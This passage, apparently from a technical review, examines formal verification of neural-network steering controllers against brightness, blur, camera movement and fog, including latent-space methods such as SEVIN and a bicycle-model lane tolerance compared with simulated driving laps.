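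Brückner and Lomuscio also tested the method from Mziou-Sallami and Adjed's *Towards a Certification of Deep Image Classifiers against Convolutional Attacks*, which gives each pixel its own range. Of 788 queries, 784 produced counterexamples, four timed out and none produced a proof. Brückner and Lomuscio attribute the failure to loose bounds, but the set of images allowed by these ranges was too large, as in the two-pixel example. Each counterexample is an actual image in that set, so a more precise verifier couldn't have proved those 784 properties either.

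### Results for camera movement

*Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* treats the camera's position or angle as the unknown. It covers flat scenes, such as road markings on a level surface, where a formula called a homography converts the original view into the view from a new position or angle.

Motion blur is harder to bound than a brightness change because pixel values don't change linearly as the camera moves. With the example camera's focal length of 320 pixels, a one-degree turn shifts the center of the image by about 5.6 pixels. A lane line 10 m ahead is 4.8 pixels wide, so a pixel can change from road to paint and back during that turn.

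The method encloses each pixel's curve between lines, in four steps:

1. Divide the range of angles into parts and sample the pixel's value at several angles in each.
2. Fit lines just below and just above the samples. The curve may still cross these lines between samples.
3. Calculate L, the fastest rate at which the violation, the amount by which the curve crosses a line, can change. If the violation is g₀ at one sample and g₁ at the next, and the samples are a distance w apart, it can't exceed (g₀ + g₁)/2 + Lw/2 between them.
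4. Split the intervals until this estimate is precise enough, then move the line by the largest possible violation.

The verifier then works with the shifted lines, which are sound. A guaranteed limit, like L, on how fast the output can change between grid points would also turn testing on a grid into a proof. For a deep network, such limits are often too loose to be useful.

The researchers proved that a digit-recognition network kept the correct label for 76% of images when the camera turned by up to one degree, 25% at up to five degrees, and none at ten. They could not prove anything for a traffic-sign network under any of six kinds of movement, with turns of up to five degrees and shifts of up to one metre. They verified a classifier that judges whether a runway is visible on 16% of images for shifts of 10 cm and on 1% for rotations of one degree.

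These percentages are less conclusive than the blur results. The lines contain every view the moving camera could record, but they also allow impossible combinations of pixel values, so an image that failed verification may still be safe under real movement. The result also depends on how the software fills the strip that comes into view at the picture's edge. For a photograph classifier and turns of up to 2.5 degrees, 34% of images were verified when the strip was filled with black and 42% when it was filled with repeated edge pixels. A lane-keeping system that crops its camera image could often fill the strip with real pixels from outside the crop.

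*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) includes a benchmark in which small networks sort indoor scenes into 20 classes while the camera moves or turns slightly. It uses a coarser description of camera movement, replacing the single unknown for the movement with 5,376 colour values that each have their own lower and upper limit.

### Training a network to be easier to certify

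If the limits are too wide, the engineer can change the network instead of the verifier. Certified training reduces an upper limit on the worst error over the whole perturbation set, while ordinary training reduces the error on each training image. The software recomputes this upper limit as the weights change.

In the two-pixel example with a brightness shift, suppose the correct command is 0.2. The computed range is [0, 0.2], so the worst error is 0.2. Training could remove this error by changing the weight on h₂ from −0.5 to 0, which would make the steering command 0.2 at every brightness. But if h₂ helped the network steer correctly on other images, the network would become less accurate on them.

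This trade-off also appears in practice. Melis, Martinez Del Rincon and Sharma (2026) write in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* that training purely on computed bounds sacrifices accuracy on clean images. Adversarial training, which uses the worst images that a search can find, often preserves more accuracy but produces networks that are hard to certify.

Some methods mix the two kinds of training. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) compared four methods after tuning each for both clean accuracy and certified robustness, and none was best in every setting. Plain interval training was best in one setting when clean accuracy had priority, while MTL-IBP, a mixed method, could reach the strongest guarantees by a small margin.

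*Certified Training for Convolutional Perturbations* (2026) extends certified training to blur, including motion blur from a shaking camera. Training against blur could reduce accuracy on clean images less than training against independent pixel changes, because the network has to withstand a much smaller set of images. A test for lane keeping would compare both the steering error on clean frames and the width of the certified limits before and after such training.

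### From class labels to steering commands

Most of these results concern classifiers. For a classifier, the verifier proves that the correct class keeps a higher score than every other class. For a steering network, it has to prove

θ − τ ≤ F(x) ≤ θ + τ

for every image x in the set, where F(x) is the network's output, θ is the correct command and τ is the permitted error. The same tools can do this. Brückner and Lomuscio, for example, define verification as proving that the output stays in a set described by linear conditions, and an interval is such a set. Parameshwaran and Wang and Ghalan and colleagues already apply bound propagation to steering outputs.

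Loose bounds do more harm in steering than in classification. If a classifier scores the correct class far above the rest, even crude bounds may prove that the label won't change. For a steering network, any excess width in the bounds counts directly against τ. For NVIDIA's command of 0.002 on a 500-metre bend, bounds 0.001 above and below the command would allow any radius from 333 to 1,000 metres.

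The permitted error τ also needs a justification. In classification, a changed label is clearly a failure, but a steering output of 0.19 instead of 0.20 may be harmless, and the share of verified frames can change sharply with τ. Reporting the computed steering limits for each frame is more useful than reporting that share, because readers can then apply a tolerance based on how much room the car has in its lane.

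Turning the camera by one degree doesn't change the correct label for a stop sign, but it can change the correct steering command, depending on why the camera turned. If the whole car turned, the controller should steer back, but if the camera slipped in its mount, the car is still pointing along the lane and the command shouldn't change. The two cases can produce practically the same image, so a network that steers from a single frame can't be right in both. The engineer therefore has to state which cause the certificate covers. If it covers a turning car, the limits on the steering output must change with the angle of the turn.

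*Probabilistic Reachable-Action Verification of Visuomotor Policies via Set-Based Training* (2026) is closer to steering because it bounds the actions of a camera-guided robot. Its tests shift and rotate the camera by random amounts that stay fixed throughout each run, which is more like a slipped camera mount than a turning vehicle. Its guarantees are probabilistic, unlike the limits that bound propagation computes.

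## Proving a bound over images produced by a learned model

A per-frame bound covers one recorded frame and its disturbed versions. A controller could pass on every frame of a recording and still steer badly on a bend, or from a position in the lane, that falls between two of them. Generative models offer a way to cover the images in between. A generative model is a neural network that learns from recorded images to produce new ones from a few numbers, called latent variables. Small changes in these numbers change the picture gradually, for example from a gentle bend to a tighter one. The part that turns latent variables into an image is the decoder. If D is the decoder and F the controller, running one after the other gives a single network,

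H(z) = F(D(z)),

and a verifier can bound its steering output over a whole range of latent variables z.

The two-pixel network from the previous section shows the benefit and the risk. Suppose a decoder with one latent variable z produces the images (0.5 + 0.3z, 0.5 − 0.3z). The two pixels always add to 1, so h₂ is 0 and the steering is 0.6z. For z between 0.1 and 1, the steering provably lies between 0.06 and 0.6, and this one proof covers many scenes. But the decoder can't make the whole image brighter. The closest it can get to the camera image (0.63, 0.57) is (0.53, 0.47), at z = 0.1. The network outputs 0.06 for the decoded image but −0.04 for the camera image, which is outside the proven range and steers the wrong way.

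### How SEVIN builds its image sets

Parameshwaran and Wang's method, SEVIN, applies this idea to lane keeping in five steps:

1. **Record.** The simulator's autopilot drives a car around a custom track in CARLA while the software stores each camera image with its steering command. The software shrinks the images to 80 by 64 greyscale pixels, or 5,120 values.
2. **Compress.** A variational autoencoder learns to reproduce the images. Its encoder reduces each image to eight latent variables, and its decoder rebuilds the image from them. Training reduces the squared pixel error plus a small penalty that keeps the encodings close to a mixture of 16 normal distributions, so that similar images have similar encodings.
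3. **Draw regions.** The researchers group the encodings by steering command. For each group, they sample points within two standard deviations of the group's mean and take the convex hull, the smallest shape without dents that contains all the points. In an example with two latent variables, they use 1,000 points and then enlarge the shape by 0.05 in every direction.
4. **Verify.** They join the decoder to the controller, and α,β-CROWN bounds the steering over each region.
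5. **Add disturbances.** They add brightened and darkened copies of the images, or blurred ones, to the recordings. They then train a separate autoencoder on each enlarged set and draw new regions.

The two safety properties require the output to be at most 0 on the region for negative commands and at least 0 on the region for positive ones. The three performance properties require the output to stay between −0.4 and −0.1, between −0.1 and 0.1, or between 0.1 and 0.4, depending on the region. Each property applies to every point in its region, not to every moment of a drive.

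### Results for brightness and vertical blur

The numbers in the table are run times in seconds for properties the tool proved ("SAT" in the paper). A dash marks a property it did not prove ("UNSAT").

| Images | Network | Output ≤ 0 | Output ≥ 0 | −0.4 to −0.1 | −0.1 to 0.1 | 0.1 to 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | NvidiaNet | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.64 |
| Clean | ResNet18 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
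| Brightness 80–120% | NvidiaNet | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.61 | 0.33 | – |
| Brightness 80–120% | ResNet18 | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.85 |
| Brightness 60–140% | NvidiaNet | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.58 | 0.39 | – |
| Brightness 60–140% | ResNet18 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.80 |
| Brightness 50–150% | ResNet18 | 0.71 | – | 0.61 | 0.59 | – |
| Blur, 1–2 pixels | NvidiaNet | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.57 | 0.37 | 0.56 |
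| Blur, 1–2 pixels | ResNet18 | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.82 |
| Blur, 3–4 pixels | NvidiaNet | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.44 | – |
| Blur, 3–4 pixels | ResNet18 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| Blur, 5–6 pixels | ResNet18 | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.89 | 0.79 | 1.82 |

The tool proved 45 of the 50 properties for disturbed images and all ten for clean images. The paper gives no results for NvidiaNet at the strongest level of either disturbance.

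The paper's text contradicts its table in three places. Parameshwaran and Wang write that NvidiaNet failed the last property at both levels of both disturbances, but the table lists that property as proved for blur of 1–2 pixels. They write that ResNet18 began to fail at the strongest level of both disturbances, but the table shows that it passed all five properties for blur of 5–6 pixels. They also write that verification took less than a second, but one proof in the table took 1.8 seconds. The table may also contain a mistake, because it gives exactly the same run time, 0.7109 seconds, for ResNet18's first property under the strongest brightness change and under the strongest blur.

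Their conclusion that ResNet18 is the more robust network is consistent with both versions. However, at the levels where they tested both networks, the difference comes entirely from one property, steering between 0.1 and 0.4.

### From decoded images to camera images

The proofs cover images that the decoder produces, and the car's controller receives images from a camera. Parameshwaran and Wang connect the two with an assumption: for every image x and its reconstruction x̂,

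|F(x̂) − F(x)| ≤ ε.

They aim for an ε of about 1% of the steering command but report no measured value. If the 1% held for every image, a proven range of −0.4 to −0.1 for the decoded images would widen only slightly, to about −0.404 to −0.099, for the camera images.

Training doesn't ensure that the model reproduces the lane lines accurately, because it weights every pixel equally, while steering depends heavily on the few pixels that show the lines. Suppose a line is one pixel wide and 40 pixels long, and differs from the road by 0.4 in brightness. Erasing it adds as much to the squared error as making the whole image too bright by only 0.035.

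An engineer can test the assumption on recorded images that the autoencoder didn't train on. For each image, the software would check whether the encoding lies inside the region, then compare the controller's outputs on the image and its reconstruction. The largest difference matters more than the average. The test covers only a sample of images, so even a good result wouldn't prove the claim about camera images.

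The same problem affects the perturbation ranges. In the formulas for brightness and blur, the strength is an explicit unknown, and the verifier covers every value of it. In SEVIN, "80–120%" describes the brightness of the training images. Nothing guarantees that the region contains an encoding for every frame at 80% brightness, or that the decoder reproduces the darkening. Hanspal and Lomuscio warn in *Efficient Verification of Neural Networks against LVM-based Specifications* (2023) that if a decoder fails to reproduce a change, verification may wrongly suggest that the network is unaffected by it. Parameshwaran and Wang show that clean and blurred images form separate clusters in latent space, which is evidence that the encoder detects the blur but not that the decoder recreates it accurately.

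Each disturbed dataset has its own autoencoder and regions, so a proof for the 60–140% range doesn't imply one for the narrower 80–120% range.

### What the regions include

The paper's formula limits the combined distance from the mean, across all eight latent variables, to two standard deviations. If the encodings in a group follow a normal distribution with the same spread in every direction, only about 14% of them lie within that distance, compared with about 95% in one dimension. Limiting each variable separately to two standard deviations would include about 69%. The convex hull of a finite sample covers less than the full region, although the enlargement adds some of it back. The images left out are the unusual ones, on which the controller may be more likely to fail.

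The regions also depend on how the researchers label the images. In one part of the paper, the label is the autopilot's recorded command, but the definition of the regions uses the controller's own output, F(x). The region for a set of commands A comes from the images for which F(x) is in A. If the controller steers left on a right-hand bend, the image therefore goes into the left-turn region, and the proof confirms that the controller steers left. The proof still rules out the command changing sign between the sampled images, but it can't show that the steering suits the road.

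For disturbed images, the effect could be worse. If blur makes the controller steer the wrong way, labelling the blurred image by the controller's output moves it into another region, and the test misses the failure it was meant to find. The two networks would also have different regions, weakening the comparison between them. Labelling every image with the autopilot's command, and keeping that label after adding blur, would avoid these problems. The paper states that disturbances leave the correct command unchanged, so the researchers may have done this.

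Even with correct labels, the properties would be loose. On an image where the correct command is −0.09, the middle performance property allows any output from −0.1 to 0.1, including a turn in the wrong direction. The safety properties are looser still, because a controller that always drove straight ahead would satisfy both.

### Speed and the cost of a better decoder

SEVIN's main advantage is that one short run covers a continuous range of road scenes. Joining the decoder to the controller makes the network deeper but reduces the number of unknowns from 5,120 to eight. With a separate range for each pixel, α,β-CROWN took 3.2 to 5.0 seconds to prove the safety properties under brightness changes, roughly seven to eleven times as long as SEVIN took for the 80–120% range.

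However, the two methods prove different things, so their times aren't directly comparable. The description of the pixel ranges is also unclear. If one range covered all the left-turn images and another covered all the right-turn images, the two would almost certainly overlap, and the controller would have to output exactly 0 on every image in both. The researchers more likely verified images one at a time, in which case the total time depends on how many they verified. SEVIN's times also exclude training a new autoencoder for each disturbed dataset.

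A more realistic decoder would narrow the gap to camera images, but it is also harder to verify. Hanspal and Lomuscio measured this with a small network that classifies faces by gender. For each of 100 queries, they asked whether the label stayed the same along the line in latent space between two encodings of a face, one for each direction of the head. They scored realism by FID, which compares generated images with real ones and is lower for a closer match:

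| Decoder joined to the classifier | Proved | Counterexample | Undecided | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very small | 61 | 39 | 0 | 219 |
| Deeper | 64 | 29 | 7 | 107 |
| Based on ResNet18 | 0 | 42 | 58 | 90 |

Their alternative removes the decoder from the proof. They attach a small invertible encoder to the classifier's internal features and verify only the inverse of that encoder and the classifier's last layers. With this method, they proved 88 to 99 of the 100 queries on the same classifier, in under three seconds each on average. They write that the approach should also work for networks with numerical outputs, which would include steering.

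This method has its own version of the labelling problem, because the classifier's early layers help to define the set of images on which the verifier tests it. Some of its counterexamples are spurious. For the face images, only 34% decoded to a picture that the classifier got wrong, before a further search nearby raised the figure. The method also does not guarantee that the latent set contains every intended variation. Hanspal and Lomuscio therefore measure how far the encodings of real intermediate images lie from the line. A lane-keeping engineer could similarly check whether the encodings of frames at 80%, 90%, 110% and 120% brightness fall inside SEVIN's regions.

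### Learned models of weather and light

A learned model can also stay tied to one image and produce only its disturbed versions. Wu, Tagomori and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts*, trained generative models on pairs of clean and disturbed images, then joined each one to an image classifier. The set for an image x is

S(x) = { G(x, μ(x) + zσ(x)) : ‖z‖ ≤ δ },

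where G is the generative model, μ(x) and σ(x) are the mean and spread of the latent variables that it has learned for x, and δ is the radius of the set. The image keeps its original label, so the circular labelling that may affect SEVIN can't arise. In exchange, each proof covers a single image again.

The researchers verified 100 small colour photographs for each kind of change, with a limit of 20 minutes per query:

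| Change | Proved, δ = 0.1 | Proved, δ = 0.2 | Proved, δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 97 | 96 | 86 |
| Contrast | 97 | 95 | 77 |
| Gaussian blur | 100 | 99 | 94 |
| Fog | 84 | 64 | 11 |

The table's fog and blur results can't be compared directly, because the radius δ counts learned standard deviations, which differ between models and images. A radius of 0.5 may be a far larger visible change for fog than for blur, which could explain why fog looks much more harmful here. A certificate would need to convert the radius into a physical quantity, such as visibility in metres.

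Image decoders often end in a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that keeps each pixel between 0 and 1. SEVIN's decoder has one for each of its 5,120 pixels, but Parameshwaran and Wang's equivalence theorem assumes that both networks use only ReLUs. Bounding F over the decoded images is still the same as bounding H over the region, as it is for any decoder. However, the verifier has to enclose each sigmoid between lines, which loosens the limits. Wu and colleagues handle the same difficulty by starting with such lines, looking for a counterexample that exists only because of the looseness, tightening the lines around it, and repeating. In one test with fog, this raised the average radius they could prove from 0.273 to 0.287, while the average run time rose from 34 to 141 seconds.

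Learned models are most useful for changes that have no simple formula. Yuan, Wang and Su (2023), in *Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification for Neural Networks*, use them for rain, changes of visual style and altered facial expressions. They organise the latent space so that each kind of change has its own direction. Disturbing an image then means moving along a line segment, which gives the verifier one unknown. Organising SEVIN's latent space this way would make it easier to interpret too. An engineer knows which steering commands a region stands for and can decode a failing point into an image, but none of the eight latent variables is designed to represent brightness or blur alone.

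For a uniform brightness change or a known blur kernel, the formulas describe the disturbance exactly, whereas a learned model adds an error that has to be measured. A learned model is useful in lane keeping because it covers the variety of road scenes. A certificate used for that purpose should also include how much of the variety its region contains, which SEVIN does not provide. *VeriFlow* (Abu Zaid, Neider and Yalçıner, 2024) presents a generative model whose regions hold a chosen share of its distribution, such as the most typical 95% of images. Because the model is invertible, it needs as many latent variables as there are pixels, so SEVIN's reduction to eight unknowns would be lost. The 95% would also refer to the model's own distribution, which matches the road only as well as the training recordings do.

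## Relating a steering bound to the room left in the lane

A verifier may prove that fog changes a network's steering by no more than half a degree. An error of that size could be harmless or put the car in the next lane, depending on lane width, speed and how long the error lasts. To judge the bound, an engineer needs a steering tolerance, which is the largest sustained steering error that keeps the car in its lane under stated assumptions. Ghalan and colleagues calculated this tolerance for their simulated car, compared it with proven bounds, and checked their conclusions against laps in the simulator.

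### From lane width to steering angle

A common requirement for lane keeping, as *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception* (2021) notes, is that the car must not cross the lane boundaries. For a car driving parallel to its lane, the lane budget is half the lane's width minus half the car's width:

(3.500 − 2.164) / 2 = 0.668 m.

The car's width of 2.164 m includes its mirrors.

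To convert this distance into an angle, the researchers used the kinematic bicycle model, which replaces the car with one front wheel and one rear wheel that roll without slipping. Suppose the car travels at speed v and its steering is wrong by a small angle Δδ, in radians. It then turns away from the lane's direction at a rate of vΔδ/L, where L is the distance between the axles. After t seconds, the error in its heading is

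Δψ = vtΔδ / L.

The car drifts sideways at a speed of vΔψ, so the drift gets faster as the heading error grows. If the steering error lasts for T seconds, the total sideways movement is

y = v²T²Δδ / (2L).

Setting y equal to the lane budget gives the tolerance:

Δδ = 2L × 0.668 / (v²T²).

In the study, v is 8.94 m/s (20 mph), L is 3.005 m and T is 1.85 seconds, so the tolerance is 0.0147 radians, or about 0.84 degrees. The networks output steering as a fraction of a 70-degree limit, and on that scale the tolerance is 0.0120.

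By the end of the 1.85 seconds, the car has travelled 16.5 m and points 4.6 degrees away from the lane. It is still moving outwards at about 0.7 m/s, and straightening it by steering 0.84 degrees the other way would take another 1.85 seconds and another 0.668 m of room. The angle also puts the front corner of a 4.7 m long car about 19 cm further out than if the car were parallel to the lane, so the corner crosses the line before the centre of the car has used up the lane budget.

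The researchers partly made up for these simplifications by fitting T to driving results. They found the steering bias at which the car began to leave the lane on highway laps, and chose T so that the formula matched it. The formula extends that result to other speeds, cars and lane widths only if T stays the same.

### Speed and the duration of the error

With T fixed at 1.85 seconds, the tolerance falls with the square of the speed:

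| Speed | Steering tolerance | Distance covered in 1.85 s |
|---|---|---|
| 20 mph | 0.84° | 16.5 m |
| 30 mph | 0.37° | 24.8 m |
| 50 mph | 0.13° | 41.4 m |
| 70 mph | 0.07° | 57.9 m |

At 70 mph, the disturbance could be allowed to move the network's output by only about a thousandth of the 70-degree limit. The verifier's bounds would also have to be much tighter, because looseness that takes up a tenth of the tolerance at 20 mph would exceed the whole tolerance at 70 mph.

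But T may change with speed, depending on what ends the steering error. If the controller sees the drift in later images and corrects it after a certain number of frames, T should stay roughly constant. If the error comes from a feature of the road, such as a patch of shade 16.5 m long, a faster car leaves it sooner. At 70 mph the car would cross that patch in 0.53 seconds. Since vT is the distance covered, the formula becomes

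y = (distance)² × Δδ / (2L),

in which speed no longer appears, and the tolerance for that patch stays at 0.84 degrees. The 0.07 degrees in the table is therefore a calculation under one assumption, and nobody has checked it by driving. The bicycle model also ignores tyre slip, which affects steering more at high speed.

A network trained well on off-centre images should correct an error sooner, which shortens T. Bends can leave less time for a correction. In *Robust Offset-Free Lane-Keeping Control Framework for Vision-Only Automated Vehicles* (2026), the same controller, in one of its settings, failed at a noise level of 2.0% on one test track and 2.3% on another. The car left the central lane on the curved sections of both tracks.

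Ghalan and colleagues report that every highway verdict stays the same over a range of T whose upper end is 1.7 times its lower end. Because the formula squares T, the tolerance varies by a factor of about 2.9 over that range, so the verdicts determine it only loosely. The range includes 1.5 seconds, roughly the time human drivers take to react to a surprise, and the researchers mention this reaction time in support of their value of T. That is weak support, because the network issues a new command five times a second and doesn't react the way a person does.

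### Why the worst frame was the wrong measure

The first test compared the tolerance with the largest steering deviation on any single frame. It rejected networks that drove well and ranked two test cases in the wrong order. Changing the threshold cannot correct the order, because if a network that stays in its lane scores worse than one that leaves it, any threshold that accepts the good network also accepts the bad one.

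In the bicycle model, how far a steering error moves the car depends on how long the error lasts, so a single frame can mislead. An error of 4.2 degrees is five times the tolerance, but if it lasts for one control step of 0.2 seconds, it moves the car sideways by only 4 cm and turns it by 2.5 degrees. An equal error in the other direction on the next step straightens the car, leaving it about 8 cm from its original line. An error of 0.84 degrees, which is equal to the tolerance, uses up the whole lane budget if it lasts for 1.85 seconds.

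The researchers therefore replaced the worst frame with an average along the route. At each camera position, or pose, they took the deviation from the network's own output on the clear image:

Δₚ(s) = δₚ(s) − δₚ(0),

where δₚ(s) is the steering at pose p when the disturbance has strength s. They then averaged over all P poses:

Δ̄ = (1/P) Σ Δₚ(sₚ).

The strength sₚ can differ from pose to pose. The network is certified if the average stays between −0.0120 and 0.0120 for every choice of strengths.

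This condition covers an enormous number of combinations but is easy to check. Each pose has its own strength, so the largest possible average is the average of the largest deviations, and the verifier can bound each pose separately. Suppose there are only two poses, with a deviation between −0.010 and 0.020 at one and between 0 and 0.010 at the other. The average then lies between −0.005 and 0.015, and the upper limit exceeds the tolerance.

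The arterial road test used 133 poses, one for every eighth control step. The researchers divided the strength range at each pose into 16 sub-intervals and bounded each with CROWN, for a total of 2,128 sub-intervals per network and condition. This took a few minutes on a graphics processor, about as long as driving the same test case. Testing every combination of ten strengths across the 133 poses would take 10¹³³ drives. Optimising CROWN's slopes took far longer and barely tightened the bounds.

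### The driving experiment

The highway is a loop that the car drove in both directions, and its tightest bends have radii of 45 to 63 m. The arterial lap is 1.42 miles long, and its tightest bends have radii of 22 to 27 m. At the two intersections on the arterial road, a path-following program that had the road's layout steered the car, and the researchers excluded those stretches from every measurement.

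They trained two networks for each road, one on clear images only and one on clear, fog, night and low-sun images. The highway networks have 5,152 and 15,456 ReLUs. The arterial networks needed larger input images to pass the driving tests, so they have 50,944 and 101,888. In part of the training, they let each network drive until it wandered from the lane, then added the path-following program's corrections to the training data. This gave the networks some training on off-centre images.

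Each network drove three laps in each condition, always at the full strength of the rendered condition. It failed if the car left its lane at any point. The table converts the paper's cross-track errors from feet:

| Network | Condition | Result of driving | Worst cross-track error | Share of lane budget | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway, clear-trained | Clear | Stayed in lane | 0.28 m | 42% | Certified (vacuous) |
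| Highway, clear-trained | Fog | Stayed in lane | 0.40 m | 60% | Certified |
| Highway, clear-trained | Night | Left lane | – | Over 100% | Not certified |
| Highway, clear-trained | Low sun | Left lane | – | Over 100% | Not certified |
| Highway, mixed-trained | Clear | Stayed in lane | 0.12 m | 18% | Certified (vacuous) |
| Highway, mixed-trained | Fog | Stayed in lane | 0.11 m | 17% | Certified |
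| Highway, mixed-trained | Night | Stayed in lane | 0.26 m | 39% | Certified |
| Highway, mixed-trained | Low sun | Stayed in lane | 0.16 m | 25% | Certified |
| Arterial, clear-trained | Clear | Stayed in lane | 0.42 m | 63% | Certified (vacuous) |
| Arterial, clear-trained | Fog | Left lane | – | Over 100% | Not certified |
| Arterial, clear-trained | Night | Left lane | – | Over 100% | Not certified |
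| Arterial, clear-trained | Low sun | Left lane | – | Over 100% | Not certified |
| Arterial, mixed-trained | Clear | Stayed in lane | 0.40 m | 59% | Certified (vacuous) |
| Arterial, mixed-trained | Fog | Stayed in lane | 0.59 m | 89% | Not certified |
| Arterial, mixed-trained | Night | Stayed in lane | 0.30 m | 46% | Not certified |
| Arterial, mixed-trained | Low sun | Stayed in lane | 0.67 m | 100% | Certified |

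Excluding the four vacuous certificates, the verification results matched the driving results in all six highway cases and four of the six arterial cases. In the other two, the network was not certified but stayed in its lane. No certified network left its lane.

The arterial road is the better test of the method because the researchers fitted T on the highway and reused it unchanged. However, only one of the informative arterial cases received a certificate, so only that case could show a certified network leaving its lane on a new road. In that case, the mixed-trained network was driving in low sun, and the car reached a cross-track error of 2.19 feet, which equals the whole lane budget to the precision the paper gives.

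### Failures at intermediate strength

For the arterial road, the researchers also calculated which strengths produced the worst average deviation. Each number below is a multiple of the tolerance, so anything above 1 in magnitude exceeds it:

| Arterial test case | Driving at full strength | Deviation at full strength | Worst single strength along the whole road | Worst strengths varying by pose |
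|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear-trained, fog | Left lane | 0.69 | 1.01, at s = 0.41 | – |
| Clear-trained, low sun | Left lane | 0.37 | 1.87, at s = 0.60 | – |
| Mixed-trained, fog | Stayed in lane | Within tolerance | Within tolerance | 1.18 |
| Mixed-trained, night | Stayed in lane | Within tolerance | Within tolerance | −1.21 |

If it had been tested only at full strength, the network trained on clear conditions would have been certified for both fog and low sun. The researchers conclude that it failed between the test cases.

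As noted earlier for fog, that conclusion doesn't explain why the car left its lane, because the laps used only full strength. The gap is wider in low sun, where the car left its lane on every lap although its average deviation was only 0.37 of the tolerance. The paper's description of its search implies that the clear-trained highway network in low sun was also within tolerance at each individual strength, yet the car it steered also left its lane. The average therefore missed three of the five failures at the strength used in the laps. Verification failed in these cases because of other strengths, or combinations of strengths, that didn't occur in the laps.

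The result for fog also depends heavily on T. Each multiple of the tolerance is proportional to T squared, so the peak of 1.01 would fall below 1 if T were 1.84 seconds instead of 1.85. With T at 1.5 seconds, which is within the range that leaves every highway verdict unchanged, the fog peak would be 0.66, but the low-sun peak would still exceed the tolerance at 1.23. The intermediate failure in fog is therefore borderline, and the one in low sun is a stronger reason to run test drives at that strength. The researchers plan such tests.

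The intermediate images may also differ from any real condition. As described earlier, a half-strength blend doesn't match fog of half the density. In low sun, the terrain put the whole arterial road in shade, so a blend darkens the road evenly as s rises. When the sun actually sets, the shadow's edge moves across the road, and the camera may record a sharp boundary between light and dark that no blend contains.

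### Were the two refusals false alarms?

The refusals for the mixed-trained arterial network in fog and at night are useful warnings only if the combined strengths of brightness change and blur that led to them can occur on a road. As noted earlier, this is doubtful for fog.

Other evidence also suggests that fog was a problem on this road. The mixed-trained network used 89% of the lane budget in fog, and its larger teacher network used 70% to 77%. The researchers also trained sixteen more mixed-condition networks for the arterial road and drove 83 laps under a stricter standard than the one in the table. No network passed, and every one that reached the fog test failed it. Neither network size nor image resolution explained the difficulty, so the researchers attribute it to the road.

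The night result is harder to defend as a warning. The car used only 46% of the lane budget, less than in clear conditions, but night had the worst verification result of the network's three disturbed conditions, with a deviation 1.21 times the tolerance. Across those three conditions, the verification results rank in exactly the reverse order of the driving results. Low sun, the only condition with a certificate, brought the car closest to leaving its lane. The laps used one disturbance strength, while the proof allowed many. Even so, the researchers rejected the worst-frame measure partly because it ranked test cases in the wrong order, and the average can do the same.

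### What averaging along the route can hide

The average deviation over the whole route can be small even if the car leaves its lane at one place. Suppose the deviation is five times the tolerance at two neighbouring poses on the arterial road and zero at the other 131. The poses are 1.6 seconds apart, and if the error lasts that long, the car moves about 2.5 m sideways under the bicycle model. The average deviation is only 10/133 of the tolerance, or about 8%. Errors in opposite directions also cancel in the average, even if they happen half a mile apart. If a network steers too far left through the first half of the lap and equally far right through the second, the car could leave the lane in both halves with an average deviation of zero.

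The wide spacing of the poses is also a problem. They are about 14 m apart, and the car covers 16.5 m in the 1.85 seconds used in the tolerance calculation. The verifier therefore checks only one or two frames in the time an error takes to use up the room left in the lane.

Averaging over short stretches would catch these local failures. For a steering error that changes over time, the bicycle model gives

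y(T) = (v²/L) ∫₀ᵀ (T − t) Δδ(t) dt.

The factor T − t gives early errors more weight, because the heading error they cause has longer to carry the car sideways. An engineer could bound the steering at every control step, put the worst limits into this formula for each 1.85-second stretch, and compare the largest y with the room in the lane. A sustained error on one bend would add up in y, while a brief spike that reverses would still mostly cancel. Some networks that drive well might fail this stricter test, so the engineer would have to check the test against laps, as the researchers did with the average.

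### The room that clear driving already uses

The deviation excludes the network's steering errors in clear conditions, yet the researchers compared it with a tolerance based on the whole lane budget of 0.668 m. A car that is already off-centre has less room. In clear conditions, the mixed-trained arterial network steered the car up to 0.40 m from the lane's centre, leaving as little as 0.27 m.

Repeating the tolerance calculation with the remaining room gives much smaller values:

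| Network | Room left after the worst clear-condition error | Tolerance at 20 mph |
|---|---|---|
| Highway, clear-trained | 0.39 m | 0.49° |
| Highway, mixed-trained | 0.55 m | 0.69° |
| Arterial, clear-trained | 0.25 m | 0.31° |
| Arterial, mixed-trained | 0.27 m | 0.34° |

These values are pessimistic if the worst error in clear conditions and the worst effect of the disturbance occur in different places or in opposite directions. The fitted T also accounts for some of the clear-condition error on the highway, since the researchers fitted it to laps that included that error. But the error was larger on the arterial road for both kinds of network, so a T fitted on the highway probably makes the arterial tolerance too large. This may help to explain why a network certified for low sun used its entire lane budget.

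The frames come from one set of camera positions along each route, so the certificate doesn't bound the steering on views from further off-centre. Large errors on those views, like the ones Stocco and colleagues found just before departures, could explain the three failures that the average missed. The fitted T can't represent this effect reliably, because one number would have to describe how every network responds to every off-centre view.

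### The missing study on motion blur

Ghalan and colleagues did not test motion blur. No published study appears to connect a proven steering bound under motion blur to the room left in the lane, although research exists on each part of the problem.

The closest work on steering is by Parameshwaran and Wang. They prove that the steering command stays within ranges such as −0.1 to 0.1 under vertical blur, but their proofs include neither a vehicle model nor a lane width. If their outputs use CARLA's usual scale from −1 to 1 and the same 70-degree limit, an output of 0.1 is a steering angle of 7 degrees. When the car should drive straight, the property would then allow an error more than eight times the tolerance at 20 mph. Proving it would therefore be far too weak to show that the car has room in its lane.

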